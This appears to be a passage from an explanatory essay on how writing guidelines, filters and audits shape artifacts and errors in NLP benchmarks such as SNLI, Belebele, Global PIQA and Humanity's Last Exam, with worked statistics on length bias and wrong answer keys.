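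RoBERTa, trained on a translated version of MultiNLI, scored 77.3% on the examples written before the remedies, 71.3% on those written for the bonus and 70.8% on those written under the limit. Most of the drop had already appeared in the bonus examples. Negation was also a sign of contradiction in the training data, so the scores may have fallen because RoBERTa lost a familiar cue, even if the new examples didn't require harder reasoning. On a test set of examples written under both remedies, RoBERTa scored 65.0% when it saw only the hypotheses, compared with 38.1% for always choosing the most common label.

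Like the Story Cloze pilots, these trials don't isolate the effect of enforcement, because none compared two groups working under the same written rule with violations rejected in only one. The groups were also small, and when ten or thirty people write thousands of examples, a few personal habits can shape the whole set. Samuel Bowman, who also led the work on SNLI, was an author of all the English trials except the one with ten students, so replications by other teams would help. The model scores are from 2020 and 2021, mostly from RoBERTa. A stronger model might find cues in the edited hypotheses that RoBERTa missed, as happened with the revised Story Cloze endings.

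### The same instructions for language models

More recent experiments have used language models instead of human writers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4 and two open models. BERT correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the resulting hypotheses without the premise, compared with 72% of SNLI's. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training examples, mostly to contradict a premise about some other activity.

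The example in the instructions seems to have influenced word choice here too. Llama 2, one of the open models, used "catch" almost only in neutral sentences, and the neutral example has puppies running "to catch a stick". Proebsting and Poliak did not test a prompt without the example, so they can't show that it was the cause.

BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored higher on hypotheses written by GPT-4 (88%) than on SNLI's own. Either the same instructions lead people and GPT-4 to similar writing habits, or GPT-4 learned those habits from SNLI. The two sets of hypotheses shared little wording, so GPT-4 probably didn't copy SNLI directly, but SNLI could still have influenced its style.

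Models that write questions about a text tend to keep choosing whatever stands out most. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compares two remedies. Asking for several diverse questions reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it. The other remedy changed the task by assigning each question to a particular sentence, which leaves a model less freedom to choose but may also produce narrower questions.

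## Belebele: checking written rules against the data

The experts who graded questions in Nangia and colleagues' trial didn't check the length of the answers, and the right answers were still longer than the wrong ones. The makers of Belebele, a reading test released in 2023, based their procedure partly on that trial but also ran scripts to check every question their writers returned. Their paper gives the rules and some results of the checks. With only 900 questions, though, such checks can miss a fair amount.

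### The rules for writers

*The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of four-option questions about 488 short passages from an existing translation benchmark. Writers at a language services company composed the questions in English. Translators then put them into other languages and scripts, for a total of 122 language variants.

One passage explains that flying helps insects escape enemies and find food and mates. Most insects can also fold their wings back, which gives them more small places to hide. The question asks what folding the wings increases, and the options are "food supply", "hiding spaces", "finding mates" and "flight speed". The passage mentions food, mates and flying, but it links folded wings only to hiding.

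The published guidelines are an abridged list of eight rules, and the writers saw a good and a bad example for each. The main requirements were:

- Most or all of the options should be plausible enough that people have to understand the whole passage.
- Nobody should be able to answer without reading the passage.
- The passage should be enough by itself, with no outside knowledge.
- If a writer copies the right answer word for word from the passage, "at least some" of the wrong answers should be copied too.

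The ban on outside knowledge is stricter in Belebele than in PIQA, where readers are supposed to know how household objects behave. Bandarkar and colleagues avoided questions that required common sense because they wanted to test only language comprehension.

It is hard to write a question that nobody can answer without the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) gives the example "Mina's sister's name is:". A reader can rule out the traditionally male names without the passage. Similarly, someone who has watched beetles crawl into cracks might guess the answer "hiding spaces" without reading the passage about insects.

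### Copied answers and shared vocabulary

The rule on copied answers is a shared-vocabulary rule in that the options all use wording from the passage, though they need not have any words in common with each other. Without the rule, a test-taker could skim the passage for the four options and pick the only one that appears there, much as a system could pick the only option containing "hinge" in the earlier example.

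This works better the more wrong answers the writer copies. If the right answer is the only copied option, the skimmer always finds it. With one copied wrong answer, the skimmer chooses between two options and is right half the time. With two, the skimmer is right a third of the time, and with all three, 25% of the time, which is the rate expected from chance. Requiring copying in "at least some" wrong answers therefore weakens the cue but doesn't remove it.

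The rule also doesn't cover the opposite case, where the right answer is in the writer's own words and all the wrong ones come from the passage. The skimmer can then pick the option that isn't in the passage. Another guideline is to mix copied and reworded answers, which should at least keep either strategy from working on every question.

### What the makers checked

In each of five rounds, Bandarkar and colleagues read a sample of the new questions and gave the writers feedback, notably on difficulty. They also explained how models approach such questions differently from people, and felt that this substantially improved the data.

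Scripts covered the questions that nobody read. They compared right and wrong answers on several surface features:

- words and phrases shared with the passage
- words and phrases shared with the question
- overlap with the particular sentence of the passage that the question resembles
- overlap with the other options
- length in words and characters

The checks build on *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), a study of the shortcuts that question writers take. In the study, 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 four-option reading questions. They were asked to make sure nobody could find the answer from the question or the passage alone. This was a soft rule, and RoBERTa still answered 42% of the questions correctly without the passage and 59% without the question. The writers' shortcuts included copying from the passage and taking the answer from its first or last sentence. Questions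 by the writers who used these shortcuts most were generally easier for models that saw only part of the input.

Bandarkar and colleagues used their features to judge whether each round was good enough. In the final round, they also removed about 20% of the questions for failing the checks. They don't give the cutoffs or say which features caused the most removals. Still, the filter turned limits on copying and length into hard rules, at least for the last round. Checks for plausibility and outside knowledge relied mostly on people reading samples.

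They then compared the features of right and wrong answers using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.81, which gives no sign of a difference. For MCTest, a reading test from 2013, it was below 0.01. The Belebele result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter had already removed questions based on the same features. The paper also gives a single p-value without explaining how it combines the features.

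A simple classifier that uses only word counts provides a more independent check. Its best version got 28% of Belebele's questions right, compared with 44% of MCTest's. Someone guessing at random would get these scores if the words revealed the answer in 4% of Belebele's questions and 25% of MCTest's. But word counts miss cues that depend on word order or meaning, and stronger models have repeatedly found cues that simpler ones missed. In *No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, large language models beat the baseline on five reading benchmarks when given only the answer options, though the paper attributes part of this to reasoning.

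Bandarkar and colleagues report these tests only for the English questions. Translation could undo the effect of the copying rule. A phrase that matches the passage exactly in English may not match it in Khmer, because different translators had already translated the passages. The question translators had to follow the passage on names, dates and units, which helps, but nobody seems to have measured overlap or length again after translation.

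Small cues matter more in languages where models score close to chance. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists Belebele scores for open models of about 85% to 90% in English and below 32% in Yoruba. A cue that added three points would account for a large part of the models' lead over chance in Yoruba.

### Testing whether writers kept a rule

A script can count how often the right option is the longer one, but the count alone doesn't show whether the writers favoured longer answers or chance did. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic to separate the two:

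z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

In this formula, p is the observed share, p0 is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of items that have the feature. For length, n excludes items whose options are equally long. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation, so z expresses the difference between the observed and expected shares as a multiple of that size. Researchers usually take values above 2 as a sign of bias when they test only one feature.

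Suppose the right answer is the longer one in 53% of two-option items, roughly the share estimated earlier for the original Story Cloze endings. With 10,000 items, the standard error is half a percentage point, so z = 0.03/0.005 = 6. Chance would produce a value that high in about one in a billion datasets. With 100 items, the standard error is five points and z is 0.6, and unbiased writers would produce a value at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

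| Items | z if the longer option is right 53% of the time | Smallest share that gives z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 900 | 1.8 | 53.3% |
| 2,500 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 51% |

Always picking the longer option gives an expected accuracy of 53% in every row. Length gives away the answer as often in the small dataset as in the large one, but the small dataset has too few items to detect this. That is a problem for benchmarks with only about a hundred items per language.

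For the word-count classifier on Belebele, p0 is 0.25 and z is about 2.1. Chance alone would give a score this high about one time in fifty. But 28% was the classifier's best result, so the makers may have picked a version that scored well by luck.

Testing many features requires a higher threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, with p0 set to one third because there are three labels. At a 1% error rate per word, about 280 words would look biased by chance, so they divided the error rate by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about z = 5. Many words still exceeded it, including some, such as "for" and "to", that were only slightly more common with one label but occurred often enough for the difference to be significant.

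The number of flagged words also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24% of SNLI's training data than in the full set, although the writers and their habits were the same. A significance test in *Possible Stories* flagged 421 words in the answer options of CosmosQA, another reading test, and 84 at a stricter threshold, but these counts are hard to compare with those from other benchmarks without knowing how many items were tested.

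A test over the whole dataset can miss large gaps within items, as with PIQA's average lengths. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark of questions about first-person videos, checks each item with a script that compares the length of the right answer with the average and spread of the lengths of the seven wrong ones. A benchmark needs both whole-dataset and item-by-item checks, because an item-by-item limit can miss a small but consistent bias, as with the Story Cloze word limits.

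Models may exploit a length bias even if they have never trained on the benchmark. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that when options differ only subtly, models answering questions about images tend to treat a longer one as the safer choice. This tendency raises their scores when the correct options are usually longer than the wrong ones, and lowers them in the opposite case.

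### A model of a biased writer

Gardner and colleagues describe bias as a kind of selective rejection. Imagine a writer who draws items from an unbiased pool, in which the longer option is right half the time. Whenever the shorter option is right, the writer throws the item away with probability r and draws again. For every item kept with a longer right answer, there are then 1 − r with a shorter one, so the share with a longer right answer is

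p = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 50% if r is 0 and 100% if r is 1. A share of 53% corresponds to an r of about 0.11, which means the writer rejects only about one in nine of the items with a shorter right answer, too few for anyone to notice by watching the writer work.

Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people think this way. Under their model, collecting more items from the same writer leaves p unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because the biases then tend to cancel out. It doesn't help with a habit they all share, such as one they picked up from an example in the instructions.

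### When a correlation is not a fault

The formula shows whether a feature goes together with the answer, but not whether it should. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that tests of language understanding should be competency problems, which they define as tasks where no single feature, such as one word, carries any information about the answer. By this standard, even "amazing" should be no more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, because a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or used sarcastically.

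Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words and answers are correlated in nearly all language data, even when the writers aren't biased in any ordinary sense. For example, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" might be correlated with positive reviews. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes the review negative, but changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves it positive. The correlation with "pizza" would exist only because the reviewers happen to like pizza.

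Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to work out what it would take to remove both kinds. Positive and negative reviews would each have to use negation exactly half the time, so people would have to call a pizza they liked "not disappointing" as often as "delicious", and nobody writes like that. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for sorting real reviews, but they want a test of whether a machine understands how the words combine, so part of the disagreement is about what the data is for.

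Even when single words are balanced across labels, a model can do well without understanding the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that models need some of these correlations as default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. This is mainly an argument about training data, and it has less force for a test set, because models don't have to learn from it.

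*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) supports the point about pairs. Serrano, Dodge and Smith gave training examples different weights so that thousands of single words became less tied to particular labels. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of the old biases, and some associations between word pairs and labels had grown stronger.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by whether changing them would change the answer. A model should ignore a director's name in a film review, because a different name would leave the answer the same. Removing the word "not" often changes the answer, so even an ideal reader has to use it, though never by itself.

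By this standard, a length bias is nearly always a fault, since adding a few harmless words doesn't make an option right or wrong. Overlap with a passage is less clearly a fault. Joshi and colleagues count word overlap between two sentences as something readers need, because changing the shared words usually changes whether one sentence follows from the other. In a reading test, the right answer has to follow from the passage, so careful writers tend to use some of its words. Belebele's copying rule allows for this by having writers use the passage's words in wrong answers too, without banning them from right ones.

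## Global PIQA: one set of guidelines, 146 groups of authors

Belebele's questions were all written in English first, so its makers could check them once before translation. For *Global PIQA*, a 2025 benchmark of everyday common sense, people wrote new items directly in their own languages, using the two-option format of the English PIQA. All 146 groups of authors worked from the same guidelines, but the organisers could enforce some rules only in languages with more items than needed.

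### Co-authorship as the reward

Tyler Chang and Catherine Arnett led the project. It began with a call for submissions from MRL (2025), a workshop on multilingual language technology. The call asked for at least 100 original items per dataset and offered contributors authorship of the final paper if their datasets were accepted. More than 350 people in over 65 countries took part, most of them language technology researchers.

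The organisers argue that such authors know the subject and have a reason to write good items, while paid outsiders have little incentive to. The organisers also gave feedback on early drafts. When a dataset failed their checks, they usually helped its authors repair it. They rejected it mainly if the authors didn't respond or declined to make the changes.

### What the guidelines asked for

The full guidelines are on the project's GitHub page. Their main requests were:

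- The right solution should relate to the physical properties of one or more objects.
- An average native speaker should be likely to know the answer.
- The two solutions should be as similar as possible, with one clearly right and the other clearly wrong.
- The wrong solution should not be "so absurd that it is extremely obvious".
- The items should vary in length, and some should be longer than 25 words.

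The organisers also encouraged items about local foods, customs, folklore and the like, but didn't require them.

The request for similar solutions had more than one version. In its call, MRL asked for solutions that differ in only one or two words. In one of its examples, the solutions are to let stained wood sit for "several hours" or "several months". But in another, a long fudge recipe, the wrong solution adds "and 5 eggs", which is three words.

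### How the physical rule loosened

Many submissions did not fit the first request. One Amharic set covers sports, culture, history, politics and education, and a set in Mandarin and Cantonese includes geography and art. The organisers widened the scope instead of discarding all such items. The 2026 revision of *Global PIQA* defines common sense to include cultural knowledge and basic facts about the world, so a question about where a famous monument stands is allowed. This makes the second request more important, because common sense now differs from trivia mainly in being what an average speaker knows.

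The organisers still dropped about 2,000 of the 31,000 submitted items. They removed logic puzzles, programming questions and items that looked extremely easy, such as whether water becomes hot or cold when you heat it. They also wanted to remove questions about obscure historical facts, but kept a few because some languages had too few items to lose them all. If the removals left a language with fewer than 100 items, the organisers worked with its authors to get back to 100.

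One native English speaker made these decisions from machine translations. A question can look trivial in English because the translation gives the answer away, or sensible because the translation hides a mistake. The organisers repeated the step for the 18 languages whose translations later needed the most correction.

In a second review, which covered 126 of the 136 language varieties, the authors found problems that the first round had missed and changed the original wording of 7.3% of the items. They replaced 22 of the 100 Malayalam items because these made no sense, although the project required a native speaker to check every item before submission.

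### A length limit for languages with items to spare

The organisers wanted exactly 100 items per language for the official test. Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many other languages had barely 100. Before drawing the 100, they ran three filters in the order shown here, skipping any that would have left a language with fewer than 100 items.

| Filter | What it removes | Items removed, all languages |
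|---|---|---|
| Repeated stems | Items with the same stem as another item but different solutions | 60 |
| Length | Items whose solutions differ by more than 25 English-equivalent bytes | about 1,600 |
| Topic | Items that share more than half of their less common words with another item | about 1,200 |

The length limit was a hard rule for Hindi. Finnish, Icelandic and Zulu each had a single set of exactly 100 items, so the limit couldn't remove any. Ekpeye and Burushaski, two of the languages in which models do worst, also had exactly 100. Any length cue in those sets stayed in, and 100 items are too few to detect a small one.

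The limit is also fairly loose. In English, 25 bytes is about 25 characters, or four to five words, and the average solution in the 2025 release was only about 70 characters long. Two solutions could have no words in common and still pass. No separate filter enforced the request that they differ in only one or two words.

The organisers converted lengths to English bytes because most English characters take one byte each, while characters in many other scripts take two or three. They divided each length by the language's "byte premium", the estimated number of bytes it needs for text that would take one byte in English. For a language with a premium of 2, the limit would be 50 actual bytes.

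The topic filter compares whole items with each other to stop one subject from dominating a language's test. It does not restrict how much vocabulary an item's two solutions share, so an item whose solutions differ in a single word can pass.

### Why length matters for base models

The organisers limited length mainly because of how researchers test base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Asking such a model to reply with "A" or "B" often works badly. Researchers instead calculate how probable each solution is, according to the model, as a continuation of the stem. For a stem q and a solution s, the score is

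log P(s | q) / (length of s in bytes),

and the solution with the higher score counts as the model's answer.

Without the division, the shorter solution would have an advantage, because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, however sensible the text is. Dividing by length gives an average per byte, but this is only a rough correction, because the first words of a solution are often the hardest to predict.

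Suppose the first 20 bytes of any solution contribute −20 to the log-probability, and every further 20 bytes contribute −8. A 40-byte solution then scores −28/40 = −0.70, and a 60-byte solution scores −36/60 = −0.60. The longer solution scores higher, although nothing in its meaning makes it better. Neither problem arises when both solutions have the same length.

Chatbots and other models that follow instructions read both solutions and name one. Their scores don't depend on this calculation, but the models can still use length as a hint.

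### How different groups applied the guidelines

One Italian group turned most of the guidelines into hard rules. *Culturally Grounded Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Italian and English* (De Santis and Alazraki, 2025) describes 120 items about the household, cooking and entertainment. For each item, a native speaker who had not written it answered six yes-or-no questions. These included whether Italians commonly have the required knowledge, whether the solutions differ by only one or two words, and whether the wrong solution is plausible enough not to seem absurd. If any answer was no, the group revised or rewrote the item and repeated the whole assessment.

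The similarity rule needed an exception for grammar, because replacing an Italian noun can force changes in its articles, adjectives and pronouns. These changes didn't count as extra differences. In every item, the two solutions ended up the same or nearly the same length, without a separate rule on length.

The instructions asked for items of more than 25 words "if possible", but nobody had to check the total length. De Santis and Alazraki report a minimum of 26 words, but their count must include both solutions, because the longest item has 452 words and no solution has more than 223. If the instructions meant the stem and only one solution, the shortest items break the rule.

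Two Korean groups relied much more on language models. *Ko-PIQA* (Choi, Kim and Son, 2025) started with 3.01 million questions from Naver Knowledge iN, a Korean question-and-answer forum. Three language models classified each question by whether it asked for practical physical advice, and all three accepted 11,553. The researchers took 600 general questions from these and added 158 with Korean elements such as kimchi or traditional clothing. GPT-4o polished the questions and wrote the wrong solutions. Two native speakers then removed items that were trivial, inappropriate or required special expertise, which left 471. Removing near-duplicates reduced the total to 441.

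Items based on forum questions are about problems people really have. But someone who posts a question usually doesn't know the answer, so forum questions may tend to be about problems that common sense doesn't solve. Meeting the guideline on what an average speaker knows therefore depended heavily on the two native speakers.

The other Korean group, which produced *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts*, had language models write all its items and filtered them with an options-only test. Three small OpenAI models took the test and could reply that the answer "cannot be determined". The researchers deleted an item if any model picked the right solution, which removed 234 of 551 items. A human reviewer then cut the remaining 317 to 181.

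This filter was less strict than it sounds. It removed 42% of the items, but it would have removed about seven-eighths if each model had picked one of the two solutions at random. The models probably often declined to choose when they would have guessed right if forced. That may help explain why options-only scores on the finished benchmark are still well above chance.

It isn't clear how many items from these two Korean sets reached the official 100. The organisers sampled items with local content first and, among those, preferred items written without language models. Other groups had written 150 Korean items by hand, so there may have been little room for items from these two sets.

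### Scores and the people who could check them

In the 2025 release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average across all languages, at 91.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 89.5% and GPT-5 averaged 88.3%. The best open model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, at 82.4%.

These averages combine very different regional scores. Gemini scored 95.6% on Western European languages and 80.2% on languages of sub-Saharan Africa, while Gemma scored 86.1% and 67.2%.

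Human scores come from fifteen native speakers of 12 language varieties, who averaged 95.1%, with none below 91%. The organisers warn that the groups who ran these tests may have written better items. None of the 12 varieties is among those in which models do worst, so we can't tell from human scores whether the low model scores come from the models or from the items. In the 2026 revision, for example, the best model scored 59% in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan. With 100 two-option items, that is within two standard errors of the 50% expected from guessing.

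The organisers caution that the difficulty of the items varies across languages, even where a model clearly beats chance. The English items came from the original PIQA, and only 13% of them have local content. A group first corrected or excluded items with typos and nonsensical answers. Authors wrote the Greek items for this project, and all of the official ones have local content. The best score is 96% in English and 90% in Greek, but the two sets differ too much to compare these scores directly.

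### The same questions in every language

The 2026 revision adds a parallel split, in which every language has the same questions. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions with four solutions each and avoided local foods and customs. They used full questions because a half-finished sentence is hard to translate into a language with a different word order. Language models translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. The final set has 103 questions, or 101 in Ekpeye.

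Blind guessing earns 25% on these questions and 50% on the local ones, so the raw scores aren't comparable. A standard correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. The table applies it to the best model score that *Global PIQA* lists for each language and split.

| Language | Local items | Parallel items | Local, corrected | Parallel, corrected |
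|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Greek | 90% | 98% | 80% | 97% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 76% | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| Lingala | 72% | 92% | 44% | 89% |
| Isoko | 96% | 60% | 92% | 47% |
| Urhobo | 89% | 66% | 78% | 55% |
| Ekpeye | 70% | 32% | 40% | 9% |

In Malagasy and Lingala, the best models answer translated everyday questions well, so a poor command of the language can't explain most of their mistakes on the local items. Either the models lack local knowledge, or the local items are harder or contain errors.

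Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria, shows the opposite pattern. A model that does poorly on simple translated questions would be unlikely to score 96% on the local test unless the local items were easier or the solutions gave away the answer. Poor translations could also have lowered the parallel score, although native speakers corrected them. A single group submitted all 107 local items, so the filters could have removed at most seven. An options-only test in Isoko, like the one Chizhov and colleagues ran in English, would help show whether the solutions give away the answer.

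The parallel questions can't replace the local ones. The organisers acknowledge that translated tests tend to favour the source language, and the parallel questions deliberately leave out local customs. Writing directly in each language also allowed items that no translation could preserve. The group that wrote one Hebrew set warns that some of its items might have a different right answer in another language.

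However, an item with local content doesn't necessarily test local knowledge. The organisers point out that many items mention a local dish or tradition but can be answered from the rest of the text by someone who has never heard of it. The results for the Korean forum questions seem to fit this. Six of the seven models scored higher on the 87 culturally specific questions than on the full set of 441, although Choi and colleagues write in their abstract that models particularly struggle with such questions. Llama 3 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 67.8% on the culturally specific questions and 59.9% on the full set.

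The freedom given to authors does little harm to comparisons of models within one language, because every model answers the same 100 items. Even so, a score of about 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Comparisons between languages are safer on the parallel split. A large gap between a language's local and parallel scores is a good reason to have more native speakers answer its local items without seeing the answer key.

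## Humanity's Last Exam: a strict rule on difficulty and a looser check on correctness

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark released in January 2025, tests knowledge that very few people have, whereas Global PIQA was meant to test only what an average speaker of each language would know. HLE's organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, accepted a question only if leading language models had failed to answer it. Human experts then reviewed the question, but they didn't have to confirm the answer if that would take long. In later audits, reviewers disputed between 15% and 29% of the answers they checked.

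### What contributors had to write

One HLE question is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side, near a tail muscle. The test-taker must say how many paired tendons the bone supports. Most adults couldn't answer it, and many biologists would have to look it up.

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper that appeared in *Nature*. The public set has 2,500 questions. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. The main rules for contributors were:

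- The question must be precise, unambiguous and solvable, with an answer that experts in the field accept.
- Nobody should be able to find the answer with a simple internet search.
- The question must be original or combine published information in a non-trivial way. Unpublished research is allowed.
- Open-ended questions and matters of personal interpretation are not allowed.
- Each question needs a detailed solution.

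The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

Some of these rules make the answers harder to check. If a contributor picks a fact because it is hard to look up, a reviewer will also struggle to find it. If the answer comes from unpublished research, there may be no paper to compare it with.

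### Models first, experts second

Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. The models had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and on a multiple-choice question they had to do worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions (19%) passed this test. WinoGrande's filter deleted items after the writers had finished, whereas HLE's contributors could revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged revision when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested changes such as a different number of answer options.

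Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then graded the questions and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question in this round. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from the better ones, narrowing the 13,000 to about 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

The reviewer instructions in the original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) call for an "objectively correct, univocal answer". But reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a contributor's solution if this would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer can see that the hummingbird question has a single number as its answer, but probably can't find out whether the contributor gave the right number.

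Difficulty was therefore a hard rule for every question, but correctness was a hard rule only where a reviewer could confirm the answer quickly. As further checks, the organisers had students solve a sample of the questions in full and invited the public to report mistakes through a bug bounty.

### Why a failure filter collects wrong keys

A model can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake as the contributor. Models therefore fail nearly all questions with wrong keys, and a filter that keeps only questions models fail will keep nearly all of them. The filter also removes many sound questions, because models can answer those.

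Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, w the share of these that models fail, and s the share of sound questions that models fail. After the filter, the share with a wrong key is

e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × s).

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the models fail 49 of those 50. The table shows what happens as the models get better at the other 950.

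| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
| 20% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 10% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 5% | about 48 | 49 | 51% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row. The share of wrong answer keys rises only because better models answer more of the sound questions, which the entry rule then excludes. The same rule therefore produces a worse benchmark as models improve, unless the review improves too.

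In the 20% row, reviewers would receive 239 questions, 49 of them with wrong answer keys. To bring the share of wrong keys back to the original 5%, they would have to catch 39 of the 49 without rejecting any sound question.

We can apply the same calculation to HLE's numbers. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed 98% of those, about 3,400 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers would have had a wrong key, or 26%. This is only an illustration, because the 5% is invented and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but it shows that an error rate of 15% or more can occur without careless contributors.

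Ambiguity also makes a question more likely to pass the filter. If two answers are defensible and the key lists only one, models that give the other are marked wrong. A contributor who wants the prize money has a reason to keep rewording a question until the models miss it, and making it less clear is one way to do that.

### FutureHouse's audit

FutureHouse develops AI agents that search scientific literature. When it tested them on HLE's chemistry and biology questions, some official answers looked wrong, so it audited the answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects. FutureHouse blamed this on the incentive to write questions that models would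 fail.

FutureHouse gave a margin of 3.7 percentage points and called it a 95% confidence interval. By the usual formula, a margin that small would need a sample of almost 600 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in chemistry, biology and medicine. A margin of 3.7 points does match the standard error for a sample of 150. If FutureHouse reported the standard error, the 95% range runs from about 22% to 36%.

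One of the disputed questions is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the noble gases on Earth omit it. The question calls for one precise answer, as the rules require, and a reviewer could easily have approved it in five minutes.

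Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded from the relevant US standard that this limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampule immediately.

FutureHouse's objection to a third question seems weaker. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been recorded eating. The keyed answer is nectar, and FutureHouse found no good source for this. However, three of the five answer choices come from species found only in New Zealand, where no snakeflies live, so a test-taker can narrow the choices to nectar and fungus. Someone who only searches for papers on snakeflies and nectar would miss this. Searching the literature is also a poor way to check answers based on unpublished research, which HLE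 allowed.

### The organisers' reply

The organisers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts for each question. Phan and colleagues report that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule they say is closer to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

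The two sides are closer than 29% and 18% suggest. The organisers' 25% is well within the uncertainty of FutureHouse's estimate, so both found a similar share of questions to which at least one competent reader objects. They disagree about how many of those objections are valid. Several reviewers can judge this better than one, who may not know the paper that settles the matter. But at least one specialist would contest the answers to about one in four questions, and such answers are a poor fit for a rule that requires answers accepted by experts, even if they turn out to be correct.

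Physics has a similar problem. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors judge scientific reasoning, researchers closely reviewed 99 of HLE's physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They had picked text-only questions that need an exact answer and several steps of reasoning, so the result may not hold for physics questions in general. They later dropped 11 more questions, some because the problem was badly posed or contradicted itself. Three of the 11 described an imaginary universe without giving enough of its laws to determine the answer.

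| Review | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, 2025 | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% conflict with published research |
| Organisers, several experts per question | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disagreement |
| Same review, one objection is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% disagreement |
| Organisers' overall estimate | Public set | 15.4% disagreement |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 multi-step physics questions | 16% incorrect or unphysical |

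The organisers say that their rates are in line with those of other difficult expert benchmarks. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, had errors in 42% of its 350 problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of the problems and removed 12 in 2026, after an AI-assisted review flagged errors.

### Corrected versions and current scores

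FutureHouse published HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that people and its AI tools had validated. This set should contain fewer wrong answer keys, but it may also favour questions that literature-searching agents can answer, because such agents helped select them. HLE's organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting, but because the test changes, researchers can't directly compare scores from different dates.

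The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. All require an open answer, so models can't use cues in the options or guess from a short list. On the original HLE, models scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on the others. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original among its legacy tests.

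Scores on the original have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% in the first results, and GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 without tools in October 2026. The last two results come from different models under different conditions, so they don't show which set is harder.

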